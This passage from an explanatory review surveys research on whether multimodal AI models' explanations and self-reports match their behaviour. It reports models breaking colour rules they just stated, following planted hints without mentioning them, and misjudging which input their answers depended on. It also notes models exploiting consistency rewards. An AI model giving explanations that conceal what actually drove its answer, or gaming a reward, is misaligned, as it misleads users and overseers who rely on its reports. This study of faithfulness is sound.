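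*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists other tests, such as asking for the answer before the reasoning is finished or paraphrasing the reasoning. Chen and colleagues and Huang and colleagues report none of these for their trained models. Huang and colleagues show attention maps for one question, in which the ACRE model gave more weight to the options and its own reasoning than the GRPO model did. This hints that the ACRE model used its reasoning more, but it is only one example.

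Other results make the objection plausible. On Kancheti and colleagues' seven tests, the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 64.2% when it answered without reasoning. After training, its reasoning almost always matched its answer, and it scored 67.2%. It may therefore have been able to reach most of its answers without the reasoning. *CLARity* (2025), on training language models as experts in a field, reports that models can exploit consistency rewards. A 7-billion-parameter judge could spot contradictions but often lacked the knowledge to distinguish real reasoning from a plausible shortcut. The remedy was to train the model to analyse each option explicitly before rewarding consistency.

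There is also evidence that written reasoning can affect the answer. In *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), multimodal models were more confident in an answer when their reasoning mentioned it more often, even if it was wrong. When a model reasoned and answered repeatedly with access to its earlier text, its confidence rose to nearly 100% after one round. Reasoning that builds towards a conclusion makes a model more likely to give that conclusion as its answer, so some agreement probably comes from the answer following the reasoning, though the same process can make the model overconfident in a mistake.

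How much the reasoning matters also depends on the question. *From Perception to Integration* (2026) tested when multimodal models could first give the correct answer to composite questions. Before reasoning began, neither reading the answer from the models' internal activations nor asking for it immediately was consistently accurate across models. The correct answer became available during the reasoning, though often well before the end. For such questions, a reward for agreement can act on reasoning that helps produce the answer, whereas for simple visual questions it may only improve the written explanation.

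Faithfulness can also conflict with accuracy. As Cox and colleagues note, a model that ignores a mistake planted in its reasoning gives the better answer but is unfaithful to its written reasoning. A good reward should therefore let the model correct the mistake openly.

One response to the objection is to reward faithfulness more directly. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) proposes using tests with altered inputs as training objectives. In these tests, the researcher changes whatever the reasoning called decisive and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as the reasoning implies. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) also trains for faithfulness. Its default prompt requires only that the reasoning support the final answer, but another prompt instructs the model not to omit anything causally important.

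For the bakery photograph, such a test would change the sign from CLOSED to OPEN. If the model still answered "closed", its explanation about the sign would earn no reward, even if it had matched the original label.

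## Colour naming: models that break the rule they have just stated

An explanation of a single label covers only one case, so a model can fit the explanation to the label. A general rule is easier to test because it also applies to new cases. If a model's rule is that an apple must be at least 50% red to count as red, researchers can show it apples with more or less red and compare its labels with the rule.

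Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026), in *When to Call an Apple Red*, ran this test on five multimodal LLMs and 173 people. Each model and person stated a threshold for the minimum share of an object's pixels that must have a colour for the object to count as that colour. They also labelled drawings that the researchers had partly coloured in.

### The drawings and the prompts

The Graded Color Attribution dataset contains about 20,000 images made from black-and-white line drawings. A program filled each drawing with one colour, in small square patches, until it reached one of 13 levels of coverage between 0% and 100%. The black outlines don't count towards coverage. The dataset has three kinds of drawing:

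- objects in their usual colour, such as a red ant
- objects in an unusual colour, such as a blue strawberry
- simple shapes, such as a yellow pentagon, which have no usual colour

The objects and their unusual colours come from a dataset of recoloured pictures that Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Pixels Versus Priors*.

For each image, the question was what colour the object in the image is. A half-red apple has no single correct label, so the test needs no reference answer and avoids the doubtful labels that complicate visual entailment. The models stated their rules under four prompts:

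1. Standard: the model receives the image, then states a rule and a label in one response.
2. Visual-Prior: the model receives the image and states a rule, then gives the label in its next response.
3. Post-hoc: the model gives the label first and the rule afterwards.
4. Text-Prior: the model states the rule before it receives the image.

Only Text-Prior fixes the rule before the model has any information about the case.

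The human participants each labelled 90 drawings by choosing between "white", the added colour and a third colour that wasn't in the picture. They set their threshold on a slider before or after labelling the drawings.

### Scoring a violation

A response follows the rule if the label is the added colour and coverage is at or above the stated threshold, or if the label is "white" and coverage is below it. Any other response is a violation.

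Suppose a model states a threshold of 60% and then labels a drawing of a banana that is 30% yellow and 70% white (these figures are invented). The rule requires "white", so answering "yellow" would break it. The table adds four more drawings of the banana.

| Yellow coverage | Label under the 60% rule | Model's label | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | White | White | No |
| 30% | White | Yellow | Yes |
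| 50% | White | Yellow | Yes |
| 70% | Yellow | Yellow | No |
| 90% | Yellow | Yellow | No |

The model breaks its stated rule in two of five cases, but a threshold of 30% would fit all its labels. A participant can therefore state one threshold while consistently applying another. Nemitz and colleagues call the threshold that a participant's labels imply the empirical threshold.

They use "faithfulness" to mean the share of labels that follow the stated rule. This share doesn't show whether the labels depended on the rule, because a label can match the rule for other reasons.

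### Results by model and type of object

Models and people almost always named the added colour when it covered more than 55% of an object. Below that, their answers differed. When an object's usual colour covered only 20% of it, all five models named that colour for most objects, whereas people answered "white" about 70% of the time. Four of the models also named a colour for 15–25% of objects that had no added colour, which Claude Opus 4.6 and the human participants never did. No model named a colour for shapes that had none added.

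The table gives each model's calibration error, the average gap in percentage points between how often the model named the added colour and how often its own rule required it. A model that always followed its rule would score zero.

| Model | Usual colour | Unusual colour | Shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.6 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| GPT-5 | 21.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 25.1 | 17.4 | 12.1 |
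| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27.8 | 21.7 | 14.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 33.2 | 31.1 | 23.4 |

Every model departed furthest from its rule on objects in their usual colour and least on shapes. Larger models generally did better, though GPT-5 did worse on shapes than GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

The paper's best-known figure is that GPT-5-mini broke its rule in nearly 60% of cases on objects with strong colour associations. This appears to be the rate at the worst level of coverage, not the average. In one published example, GPT-5-mini stated a threshold of 50%. Only six of the 13 levels lie below that, so even a model that never answered "white" would break that rule in only 46% of cases if each level had the same number of images. The average error of 25 points better describes GPT-5-mini's overall behaviour.

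The violations were not just borderline cases. They were most common between 20% and 50% coverage, often well below the stated threshold.

### Why familiar objects cause more violations

Nemitz and colleagues attribute the pattern to colour associations learned in training, which compete with the picture and the stated rule. Other studies have found that these associations affect answers. In *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026) showed three older multimodal LLMs greyscale pictures and asked what colour the object in each image was. The models gave the expected answer, "gray", for only 15–23% of objects. Simple classifiers could also recover an object's usual colour from the internal features of image encoders. With the largest version of one encoder, DINOv2, the classifiers were 51.8% accurate on greyscale pictures,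 compared with 14% for always guessing the most common colour.

The effect extends beyond colour. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) found that models averaged 17% accuracy when counting features in altered versions of familiar images, such as an Adidas-like logo with a fourth stripe.

However, models don't always name the colour they have learned to associate with an object. When Golovanevsky and colleagues recoloured whole objects, three models named the visible colour more than 80% of the time. The learned association may influence the answer more when only part of the object is coloured.

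The unusual colours are harder to explain. An association between strawberries and red could lead a model to call a mostly white strawberry red, but it doesn't obviously explain why a model would call one blue. Nemitz and colleagues argue that recognising the object is enough to interfere with the rule. The drawings may also contribute, because lines and other non-white details took up about 34% of the object drawings before colouring but only 14% of the shapes. This difference can't explain why the usual colour produced more violations than an unusual one, since those two sets use largely the same drawings.

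### Whether the models misjudged the coverage

A model could break its rule by accident if it overestimated how much of the object was coloured. To check this, Nemitz and colleagues separately asked the models what percentage of the object's pixels had the colour. GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6 gave close estimates, so poor estimation is unlikely to explain most of their violations. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.5-9B tended to overestimate, which may explain some of their violations.

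A model can give a good estimate in response to one prompt and a poor one in response to another. Claude Opus 4.6, the most faithful model, did this in its published responses to an apple that was 10% red.

| Prompt | Stated threshold | Model's estimate of red | Label | Follows the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 30% | Not reported | Red | No |
| Visual-Prior | 30% | 15–25% | Red | No |
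| Post-hoc | 75% | 10–15% | White | Yes |
| Text-Prior | 65% | 30–40% | White | Yes |

The Visual-Prior response is the clearest violation. The model estimated the coverage to be below its own threshold and described the apple as "predominantly white", but still answered "red". Misjudging the coverage does not explain this, because the answer conflicts with the estimate the model wrote.

### Whether people follow their own rules

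People also departed from their stated thresholds. Those who set the threshold first chose 60% on average, but their labels implied about 33%. Those who set it last chose 52%, but their labels implied 26%. Nemitz and colleagues still describe people as faithful to their rules, arguing that people overestimate how much of a picture is coloured. Someone with a 60% threshold who perceives a 35% yellow banana as 60% yellow would be following their rule by answering "yellow".

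This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't ask participants to estimate coverage. It would account for the whole gap only if people perceived 33% as 60%, an error of 27 percentage points. There is independent evidence of a bias in this direction. *No evidence for social factors in the overestimation of individuals* (Gayet, Sahakian and colleagues, 2022) describes a well-established tendency to overestimate the share of a minority, such as a few blue marbles among many red ones.

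The size of the bias is less certain. In *Evidence of a cognitive bias in the quantification of COVID-19 with CT*, 40 radiologists estimated how much of a lung was coloured red in artificial scans. They were accurate on simple images but overestimated by about 10 points on images designed to be misleading. Nemitz and colleagues cite a study by Warden, Witt and colleagues (2025), but it is about overestimating how much colours and sizes vary, not how much area a colour covers.

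The other evidence for human consistency has a similar gap. People's labels were about 80% consistent with their empirical thresholds, but those thresholds come from the same labels. As in the banana example, this shows that people labelled the drawings consistently, but not that they used the rule they stated. The group that stated higher thresholds also had a higher empirical threshold, but these are group averages, so they don't show whether individuals followed their own rules.

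The firmer difference between people and models is that every model followed its rule less closely when the object had a familiar colour. People followed theirs equally closely for ants, blue strawberries and pentagons.

### What a rule stated in advance adds

In the sewing example from visual entailment, Llama 3.2 Vision's explanation changed when its label changed, so the two always agreed. A threshold stated before the image arrives can't change to match the label. It also commits the model to a label at every level of coverage, which gives the model many chances to be wrong. Researchers can test other predictions that models make about themselves in the same way. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) does this for predictions about missing inputs.

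The timing matters because, under the three prompts that included the image, the stated threshold usually rose as more of the drawing was coloured. Averaged over all four prompts, Qwen3.5-9B's threshold for familiar objects rose from about 30% when the drawing had no colour to over 60% when it was fully coloured. GPT-5's rose by only about three points. Under Text-Prior, the thresholds showed almost no such trend, as expected.

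Violations can be hidden when a model changes its rule from one drawing to another. If it lowers its threshold to 30% for a drawing that is 35% red, the answer "red" follows that rule but would break the 60% rule the model states for another drawing. A user who sees only one response could not notice the inconsistency.

### Whether the threshold is a real rule

People seem to have standards for how much colour makes something red, though they may not be able to express them as percentages. In *Color adjectives, standards, and thresholds*, Hansen and Chemla (2017) showed 42 people pairs of cartoon aliens with different amounts of a colour and asked them to click on, for example, "the red alien". They could also answer that both or neither were red. Their responses fell roughly into three groups: some accepted any amount of red, some required a moderate amount, and some required the alien to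 be almost entirely red. But people rarely state the percentage at which an apple becomes red, so a threshold may be an improvised answer to an odd question.

The objection is stronger for the models. The survey asked people when they would "personally" call the object that colour, while the prompt in the apple example asked the model to derive a rule for determining an object's colour. Claude Opus 4.6 justified its 75% threshold by calling it the "industry standard for color detection", which reads more like advice for designing software than a prediction of its own labels. The question about the apple's colour also didn't tell the model to apply its rule.

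The models followed their rules more closely when they answered the same kind of question about shapes, so the oddness of the question alone can't explain the extra violations on familiar objects. It could still explain some of the violations common to all three kinds of drawing.

Wording could also affect the results. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) presented the same decision to language models as a probability threshold, as a set of costs and as a bet. The models' choices implied a different threshold each time, though more capable models came closer to the instructed one. Nemitz and colleagues varied the order of the rule, image and label, and familiar objects reduced faithfulness under all four prompts. The effect is therefore unlikely to depend on one particular order, but this doesn't test other ways of asking for the rule or the colour. People also had a "white" button,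 while the models' question listed no options.

A model may have a rule but apply it badly. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) gave text-only models the probability that an answer was correct and the minimum probability required to give it. When that minimum rose by 40 percentage points, the thresholds implied by the decisions of the OLMo 3 and SmolLM3 model families rose by only 7 to 31 points. Some violations in the colour test may therefore occur because the model has trouble using a threshold, even if it knows how it labels objects. But a general difficulty with thresholds would not explain why familiar objects make the violations worse.

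*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) provides separate evidence that models misjudge their own decisions. Text models had to edit an input so that their own answer would change. They faced a trade-off between making edits that worked and keeping them small, and prompting them to predict their own answers first didn't significantly help.

But models can sometimes describe their decisions accurately. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, 2025) reports that language models could describe how much weight they had learned to give different attributes when making choices, and that further training made these descriptions more accurate. Similar training might also reduce the gap between the colour thresholds models state and the labels they give. A model could close that gap by changing either its stated threshold or its labels, and both would let users predict its labels from its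 rule.

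## Models that misreport which input their answer depended on

As with the bakery sign, an explanation can agree with the model's label and describe the input correctly but still be false about how the model reached that label. Suppose a model receives a film's poster and plot summary, labels the film "horror", and explains that the summary determined the label by mentioning a haunted house. But given the summary without the poster, the model answers "comedy", so the summary can't have determined the "horror" label.

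A model's statement about which input mattered, like a stated colour threshold, implies how the model will behave, so researchers can check it. In September 2026, Javadov and colleagues checked such statements from ten multimodal LLMs: GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and eight open models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families. They removed or restored a whole input, such as the poster, and compared the new answers with the models' statements.

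### Predicting the effect of a missing input

The main test has three steps:

1. The model receives one input, such as the plot summary, and gives an answer.
2. In the same response, it states the answer it would give if it also had the poster. It also states whether the summary is sufficient to settle the answer.
3. In a separate run, the model receives both inputs and answers again.

Predicted change is the share of items for which the answer stated in step 2 differs from the answer in step 1, and executed change is the same measure for the answer in step 3. As an invented example, suppose a model labels 100 films from their summaries. It predicts that the poster would change its answer for 10 of them, but when it receives the posters, its answer changes for 70. Predicted change is 10%, executed change is 70%, and the gap is 60 percentage points.

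The test never compares an answer with a reference label, so a model can describe its own behaviour correctly even when its answer about the film is wrong.

Javadov and colleagues used four tasks:

- Films: a plot summary and a poster, with one or more of 23 genres as the answer (300 films).
- Functions: a formula and a graph of the same function, which the model classifies as even, odd or neither (384 items).
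- Networks: a table and a drawing of the same network, from which the model calculates the maximum flow between two points (128 items).
- Driving: six camera views of a scene, split into two sets of three, with a multiple-choice question (55 items).

Ten models, four tasks and two possible starting inputs make 80 settings. The table gives the median for each task.

| Task | Predicted change | Executed change |
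|---|---|---|
| Films | 9.6% | 70.1% |
| Functions | 0.0% | 7.4% |
| Networks | 0.0% | 34.4% |
| Driving | 1.8% | 28.7% |

In 78 of the 80 settings, the second input changed more answers than the model had predicted. In the other two, it changed no answers and the model had predicted none. The gap persisted in larger models and appeared in both open model families and both closed models.

On functions and networks, the image and the text contain the same information, so adding one to the other should not change the answer. Predicting no change is still often wrong about what the model will do. When the models answered from a single input, they were more accurate with text than with the image in 19 of 20 comparisons. The median difference was 13.7 points for functions and 31.6 for networks. A model that misreads a drawing may well change its answer when it receives the table. In one setting,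 adding the text changed 82% of the answers.

The models also rarely reported that an input was insufficient. On films, they did so for a median of 11.6% of items, and the second input then changed the answer in 77.6% of those cases. Javadov and colleagues describe such reports as precise, but reports made at random would have been nearly as precise, because the second input changed about 70% of all film answers. The models had marked only 13.9% of the changed film answers as resting on insufficient input.

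The reports were more informative about driving scenes. In the median setting, whenever a model reported that it had too few camera views, its answer changed once it received the others. Models had given this warning for 58.6% of the answers that changed. For the rest, the model had said that three cameras were enough to answer the question, but its answer changed when it received views from the other three.

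### Which input the models credited

Javadov and colleagues also ran the test in the other direction. They gave a model both inputs and asked what it would have answered from each one alone. If only the predicted answer from the summary matches the answer from both inputs, the predictions imply that the model relied on the summary alone. If both match, they imply that either input would have been enough, and if neither matches, that the model needed both. They then applied the same rule to the answers the models actually gave from only one input.

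| Inputs that sufficed for the film's genres | According to the models | In the single-input runs |
|---|---|---|
| Only the summary | 48.8% | 25.5% |
| Only the poster | 8.3% | 16.9% |
| Either one | 28.6% | 19.6% |
| Neither alone | 14.3% | 38.0% |

If we add the rows, the models reported that the summary was enough for 48.8 + 28.6 = 77.4% of items, but it was enough for only 45.1%. Their total for the poster was 36.9%, close to the correct 36.5%, but they may still have credited the poster for the wrong films.

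On the network task, the models stated that either input would have sufficed for 88.3% of items, when this was true of 54.6%.

The driving task is a partial exception. Its creators had marked which camera view contains the evidence for each answer. When a model credited a single set of cameras, that set contained the marked view in 97.3% of cases. When the single-input runs indicated that the answer depended on one set, that set contained the marked view in only 86.9% of cases. The models' statements were a better guide to where the evidence was than to how the models behaved. Crediting the right set may be easier than it sounds, because the evidence was in the front camera for 38 of the 52 marked questions, and a model could do well by crediting whichever set included that camera.

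### How far the result depends on the test

The wording of the prompt may have discouraged the models from predicting a change. It included an instruction to repeat their genres if the poster wouldn't alter them, and described this as "the expected answer whenever the poster image would add nothing". Javadov and colleagues tried four other wordings with Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Removing that sentence raised the median predicted change on films from 10.3% to 32.0%. Executed change in the same settings was 68.8%, so the sentence accounted for roughly a third of the original gap between predicted and executed change. Across all four tasks, executed change was higher than predicted change in 52 of the 64 comparisons with the other wordings, equal in eight and lower in four.

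The size of the gap on films also depends on what counts as a change. In the main results, adding or dropping a single genre counted. Javadov and colleagues repeated the analysis for the eight open models with a looser rule based on overlap, which is the number of genres that appear in both lists divided by the number that appear in at least one. For example, "drama, crime, thriller" and "drama, crime, thriller, romance" have an overlap of 3/4.

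| Lists count as the same if | Predicted change | Executed change |
|---|---|---|
| They are identical | 8.8% | 72.1% |
| The overlap is at least 0.75 | 6.5% | 62.9% |
| The overlap is at least 0.5 | 0.4% | 22.1% |

Under the loosest rule, a list can double in length and still count as the same. Even so, executed change exceeded predicted change in every film setting.

A harder problem is that the models' answers were unstable. The first answer came from a prompt that also asked for the self-report, while the final answer came from a prompt that asked only for genres. Switching between these prompts without changing the input altered a median of 59.8% of the open models' single-input film answers. When the researchers used the genres-only prompt for both answers, executed change fell from 72.2% to 60.6%, still far above the 8.8% predicted. But a model whose answers change this easily would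 probably change many of them whatever the poster showed. It might be right that the poster adds little information but wrong about how stable its answer is.

Javadov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two causes. Both count as errors under their definition, because the model predicted its own answer. The result is therefore strong evidence that models misjudge how stable their answers are, and weaker evidence that they misjudge how informative the missing input is.

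Asking for a self-report also lowered the open models' accuracy by a median of 3.6 points, and by 18.4 points on networks when the models had both inputs. This fits Herrewijnen and colleagues' warning that asking a model to explain itself can lower its performance.

The largest gap in coverage is that all the main results come from models running in non-thinking mode, without a long chain of thought before the answer. In thinking mode, the two smaller Qwen3.5 models often ran out of space or repeated themselves before answering. Given only a film's summary, they produced usable self-reports for at most about 2% of items.

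The comparison with thinking mode covers two small models, Gemma 4 E2B and E4B. Thinking changed the gap between predicted and executed change by a median of only 0.2 points. It did help when the models had only the poster. E2B marked 56.7% of its answers as resting on insufficient input, up from 5.9%, and E4B marked 39.3%, up from 15.2%. Executed change in those settings was still 92.5% and 83.6%. Nobody has run this comparison on GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 or the larger open models, so their self-reports may be better when they reason first.

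### Comparing contributions with CC-SHAP

Removing a whole poster is a coarse test, and comparing outputs can only establish self-consistency. CC-SHAP is a finer test that estimates how much each part of the input contributes to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two patterns.

The estimates use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a group's reward among its members. Here the members are parts of the input and the reward is the probability of the output. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model answers "yellow" to a question about the paint on a road, and that the probability of "yellow" depends on what the model receives:

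| Input | Probability of "yellow" |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 |
| Image only | 0.3 |
| Question only | 0.5 |
| Image and question | 0.9 |

Adding the image raises the probability by 0.2 without the question and by 0.4 with it, so the image's average contribution is 0.3. Adding the question raises the probability by 0.4 without the image and by 0.6 with it, so the question's average contribution is 0.5. Dividing each contribution by the total of 0.8 gives shares of 0.375 for the image and 0.625 for the question.

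An explanation contains many tokens, so the method calculates the shares for each one and averages them. If the average shares for the explanation are 0.7 for the image and 0.3 for the question, the score is the cosine similarity of the two patterns:

CC-SHAP = (0.375 × 0.7 + 0.625 × 0.3) / (√(0.375² + 0.625²) × √(0.7² + 0.3²)) = 0.81

A score of 1 means the inputs contributed in the same proportions to the answer and the explanation, 0 means the two patterns are unrelated, and −1 means they are opposite. Scores can be negative because an input can lower the probability of an output. The real measure treats every text token and image patch as a separate input, so it can detect when the answer depended on one area of a picture and the explanation on another.

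Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, applied the measure to four open models with 7 billion parameters each. They also calculated text's share of the total contribution, ignoring plus and minus signs. The table shows the results for explanations written after the answer. VQA asks open questions about photographs, and VALSE mostly asks the model to choose between a correct caption and a slightly altered one.

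| Model | Text share, VQA answers | Text share, VQA explanations | CC-SHAP, VQA | CC-SHAP, VALSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 87% | 63% | 0.22 | −0.04 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 97% | 69% | −0.07 | −0.06 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 89% | 84% | 0.12 | −0.05 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 85% | 83% | 0.43 | 0.12 |

Text contributed far more than the image to every model's answers. The image contributed more to the explanations than to the answers, by up to 28 points on VQA. A model may therefore describe the picture in detail when explaining an answer that depended mostly on the wording of the question. The newest of the four models, mPLUG-Owl3, had the smallest shift and the highest CC-SHAP scores. All four date from 2023 or 2024, so the results may not hold for current models.

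A model can have a high text share and still use the picture, because the text includes the question, and most answers become unlikely when the question is removed. The gap between answers and explanations is more informative, but it may arise only because explanations mention more visual details. "Yellow" is one word, while an explanation might also mention traffic cones and a closed lane. The model must use more of the image to generate those words, even if the explanation correctly reports why it answered "yellow".

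CC-SHAP assumes that a faithful explanation draws on the input in the same proportions as the answer, so the score would drop even if the proportions differed for a legitimate reason. It also gives every token of the explanation equal weight, so "the" counts as much as "yellow". Parcalabescu and Frank chose equal weighting as a fair default but did not show that it is better than the alternatives.

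The scores are also estimates, because the method samples only a few of the possible combinations of input parts. For an input with 72 parts, it samples 145 combinations (twice the number of parts, plus one) out of 2⁷², or about 5 × 10²¹. Even so, one example took about 7 minutes on a data-centre graphics processor, and about 25 minutes for the LLaVA-NeXT models. At 25 minutes each, 100 examples take almost 42 hours. Because of these running times, Parcalabescu and Frank used only 100 examples from each dataset.

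The researchers consider the extra computation worthwhile because tests that need less of it fail on open questions. On VQA, three models scored about 100% or 0% on the tests that edit the chain of thought, much as GPT-2 had. This happens because the wording of an open answer changes easily, and a program can't always tell whether the meaning has changed too. BakLLaVA, for example, placed a horse "on the sidewalk", then at a "city intersection" after the researchers inserted an irrelevant phrase.

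In their earlier work on text-only models, Parcalabescu and Frank found that CC-SHAP agreed most often with a test that inserts a phrase and checks whether the explanation mentions it. But agreement between tests doesn't prove that either measures faithfulness. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) proposes a more direct check, in which researchers edit a model so that they know which of two explanations is faithful, then count how often a measure gives that explanation the higher score.

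### Hints that the explanation leaves out

Researchers can plant a hint so that they know one possible influence on the answer without having to estimate it. They ask the same question with and without the hint, which points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option when the hint is included, and its explanation doesn't mention the hint, the explanation has probably left out something the answer depended on.

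In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) put hints in the picture, the text or both. The table shows how often models followed the hints when the picture and text hints pointed to the same wrong colour for a polygon. It includes only questions the model had answered correctly without hints.

| Model | Questions | Followed the hints | Followed them and named neither |
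|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50 | 49 | 6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48 | 24 | 0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 33 | 33 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18 | 16 | 11 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 34 | 12 | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 36 | 15 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 42 | 20 | 0 |

The samples are small, and the researchers tested the three closed models under different conditions, so the table isn't a ranking. Results for the same model also varied widely between tasks. GPT-6 Luna followed none of the hints on 48 questions about recoloured photographs. On 22 questions about art style and visual similarity, it followed the hints 19 times and never named them.

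A model can name a hint in its explanation and still follow it. When only the picture contained a hint, Qwen2.5-VL-7B followed it on 44 of the 50 polygon questions and failed to name it in 40 of those cases. Adding a matching text hint raised the number of wrong answers to 49, but only six of the explanations named neither hint.

The explanations were also incomplete. Of the 49, 40 named the text hint but only eight named the hint in the picture. The study can't show whether the model failed to detect the marks in the picture or detected them and left them out.

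Asking the model to list its evidence and acknowledge any hints had a similar effect. On 40 polygon questions, the number of wrong answers that mentioned neither hint fell from six to zero, but the model still followed the hints 39 times. On the recoloured photographs, the same request raised the share of answers that followed the hints from 83.1% to 95.4%.

*Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, by Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues, tested two ordinary models and two trained for reasoning. Each mathematics problem was contained entirely in a picture, and a text hint suggested a wrong answer. All but the subtlest kind of hint consistently drew the models towards that answer. The reasoning models were more likely to mention the hint, while the ordinary models more often followed it without mentioning it.

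In one example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B calculated an angle of 55°, noted that this wasn't among the options, and answered 90°, the option in the hint. Its reasoning didn't mention the hint. A reader who didn't know about the hint would notice only that the answer contradicted the reasoning.

Such contradictions were easier to find in the ordinary models' short explanations than in the reasoning models' long chains of thought, which often worked the hint into a coherent argument about the diagram. A judge model that was not told about the hints classified each answer as based mainly on the picture or mainly on the text, and it did worse on the reasoning models. More coherent reasoning can make it harder to tell which input an answer depended on.

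### Evidence that self-explanations help predict behaviour

The strongest contrary evidence comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, by Mayne, Kang and colleagues, where a model's explanations helped other models predict its answers to related questions.

They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on questions such as whether a patient has heart disease. Each related question changed up to two details of the case, and five other models made the predictions. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

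gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the percentage reduction in the predictors' mistakes, so a rise in accuracy from 70% to 79% is a gain of 0.09 / 0.30 = 30%. Explanations from all 18 models helped, with gains of between 11.0% and 36.5%.

Only a small part of this gain seems to come from information that the model alone has. When Mayne and colleagues replaced GPT-5's explanations with those of other models that had given the same answer, the gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. For the other four families, it fell by 1.7 to 3.0 points. This consistent advantage for a model's own explanations suggests that models have some access to their own decision process. But about nine-tenths of the gain remained when the explanations came from other models, which could only have been explaining the answer.

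These results are compatible with those of Javadov and colleagues, because an explanation can be informative without being fully reliable. The two studies also cover different situations. Mayne and colleagues used tables converted into text, with no images, so they didn't test whether a model can report how much it relied on a picture.

They also criticise hint tests, which they expect to become less informative as models improve. If a model ignores every hint, the test has nothing to measure. GPT-6 Luna's results on recoloured photographs fit this prediction, but its answers about art style show that hints can still sway a recent model.

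Although explanations improved prediction on average, some made it worse. After 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, all five observers predicted incorrectly. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The explanation was consistent with the first answer, and it was apparent only from the second that the principle hadn't determined the model's choice. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma.

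## How people respond when an explanation conflicts with a verdict

When a model's explanation conflicts with its label, the user has to decide what to make of both. A common worry is that such contradictions undermine trust in interactive systems. The argument has three premises:

1. People decide whether to act on a label partly from its explanation.
2. An explanation helps with that decision only if it bears on whether the label is right.
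3. An explanation that contradicts the label takes that help away.

If all three are true, contradictions give people less reason to trust the system. Whether this is bad depends on whether the system deserved their trust. A contradiction may lead users to lose deserved trust and reject a correct label because its explanation made no sense. But it should also make them less likely to place undeserved trust in a wrong label because its explanation was persuasive.

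In a hypothetical case, a model labels 100 pictures and gets 80 right. Ten of its explanations contradict their labels, and six of those ten labels are wrong. A user who rejects all ten avoids six of the 20 wrong labels and loses four of the 80 correct ones. If the developer then trains the model to write explanations that always fit its labels, without changing the labels, the user can no longer spot those six errors.

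### How explanations change what people accept

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested the first premise in a text-only experiment. Each of 308 people answered eight two-option factual questions with the help of prepared responses from a fictional model called Theta. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, but the participants didn't know this. Some responses contained only an answer, while others added an explanation, links to sources or both.

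| Added to the answer | Agreed with correct answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

An explanation alone raised participants' agreement with both correct and wrong answers, so it increased deserved and undeserved trust alike. Sources alone raised agreement with correct answers and lowered it with wrong ones, although 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link.

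People can be persuaded even on questions they could easily judge for themselves. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) collected 3,000 plausibility ratings for answers to common-sense questions. Arguments written by language models raised the average rating when they supported an answer and lowered it when they opposed one.

The kind of explanation also matters. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) used science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They recruited high school graduates, who could follow an explanation but probably couldn't solve the problems. Each of the five conditions had 25 participants, who judged four correct and four wrong answers.

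| Shown with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures only partly support this, because the full reasoning led participants to accept more correct answers but didn't change how many wrong ones they accepted. Each percentage also comes from only about 100 judgments, so a difference of a few points could easily be due to chance.

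Explanations can help people catch a model's errors. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment with questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Participants who saw a model's answers and explanations agreed with 89.2% of its correct answers and chose the right answer to 47.5% of the questions it got wrong. Their overall accuracy was 72.5%, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only the model's answers and 60% for the model alone.

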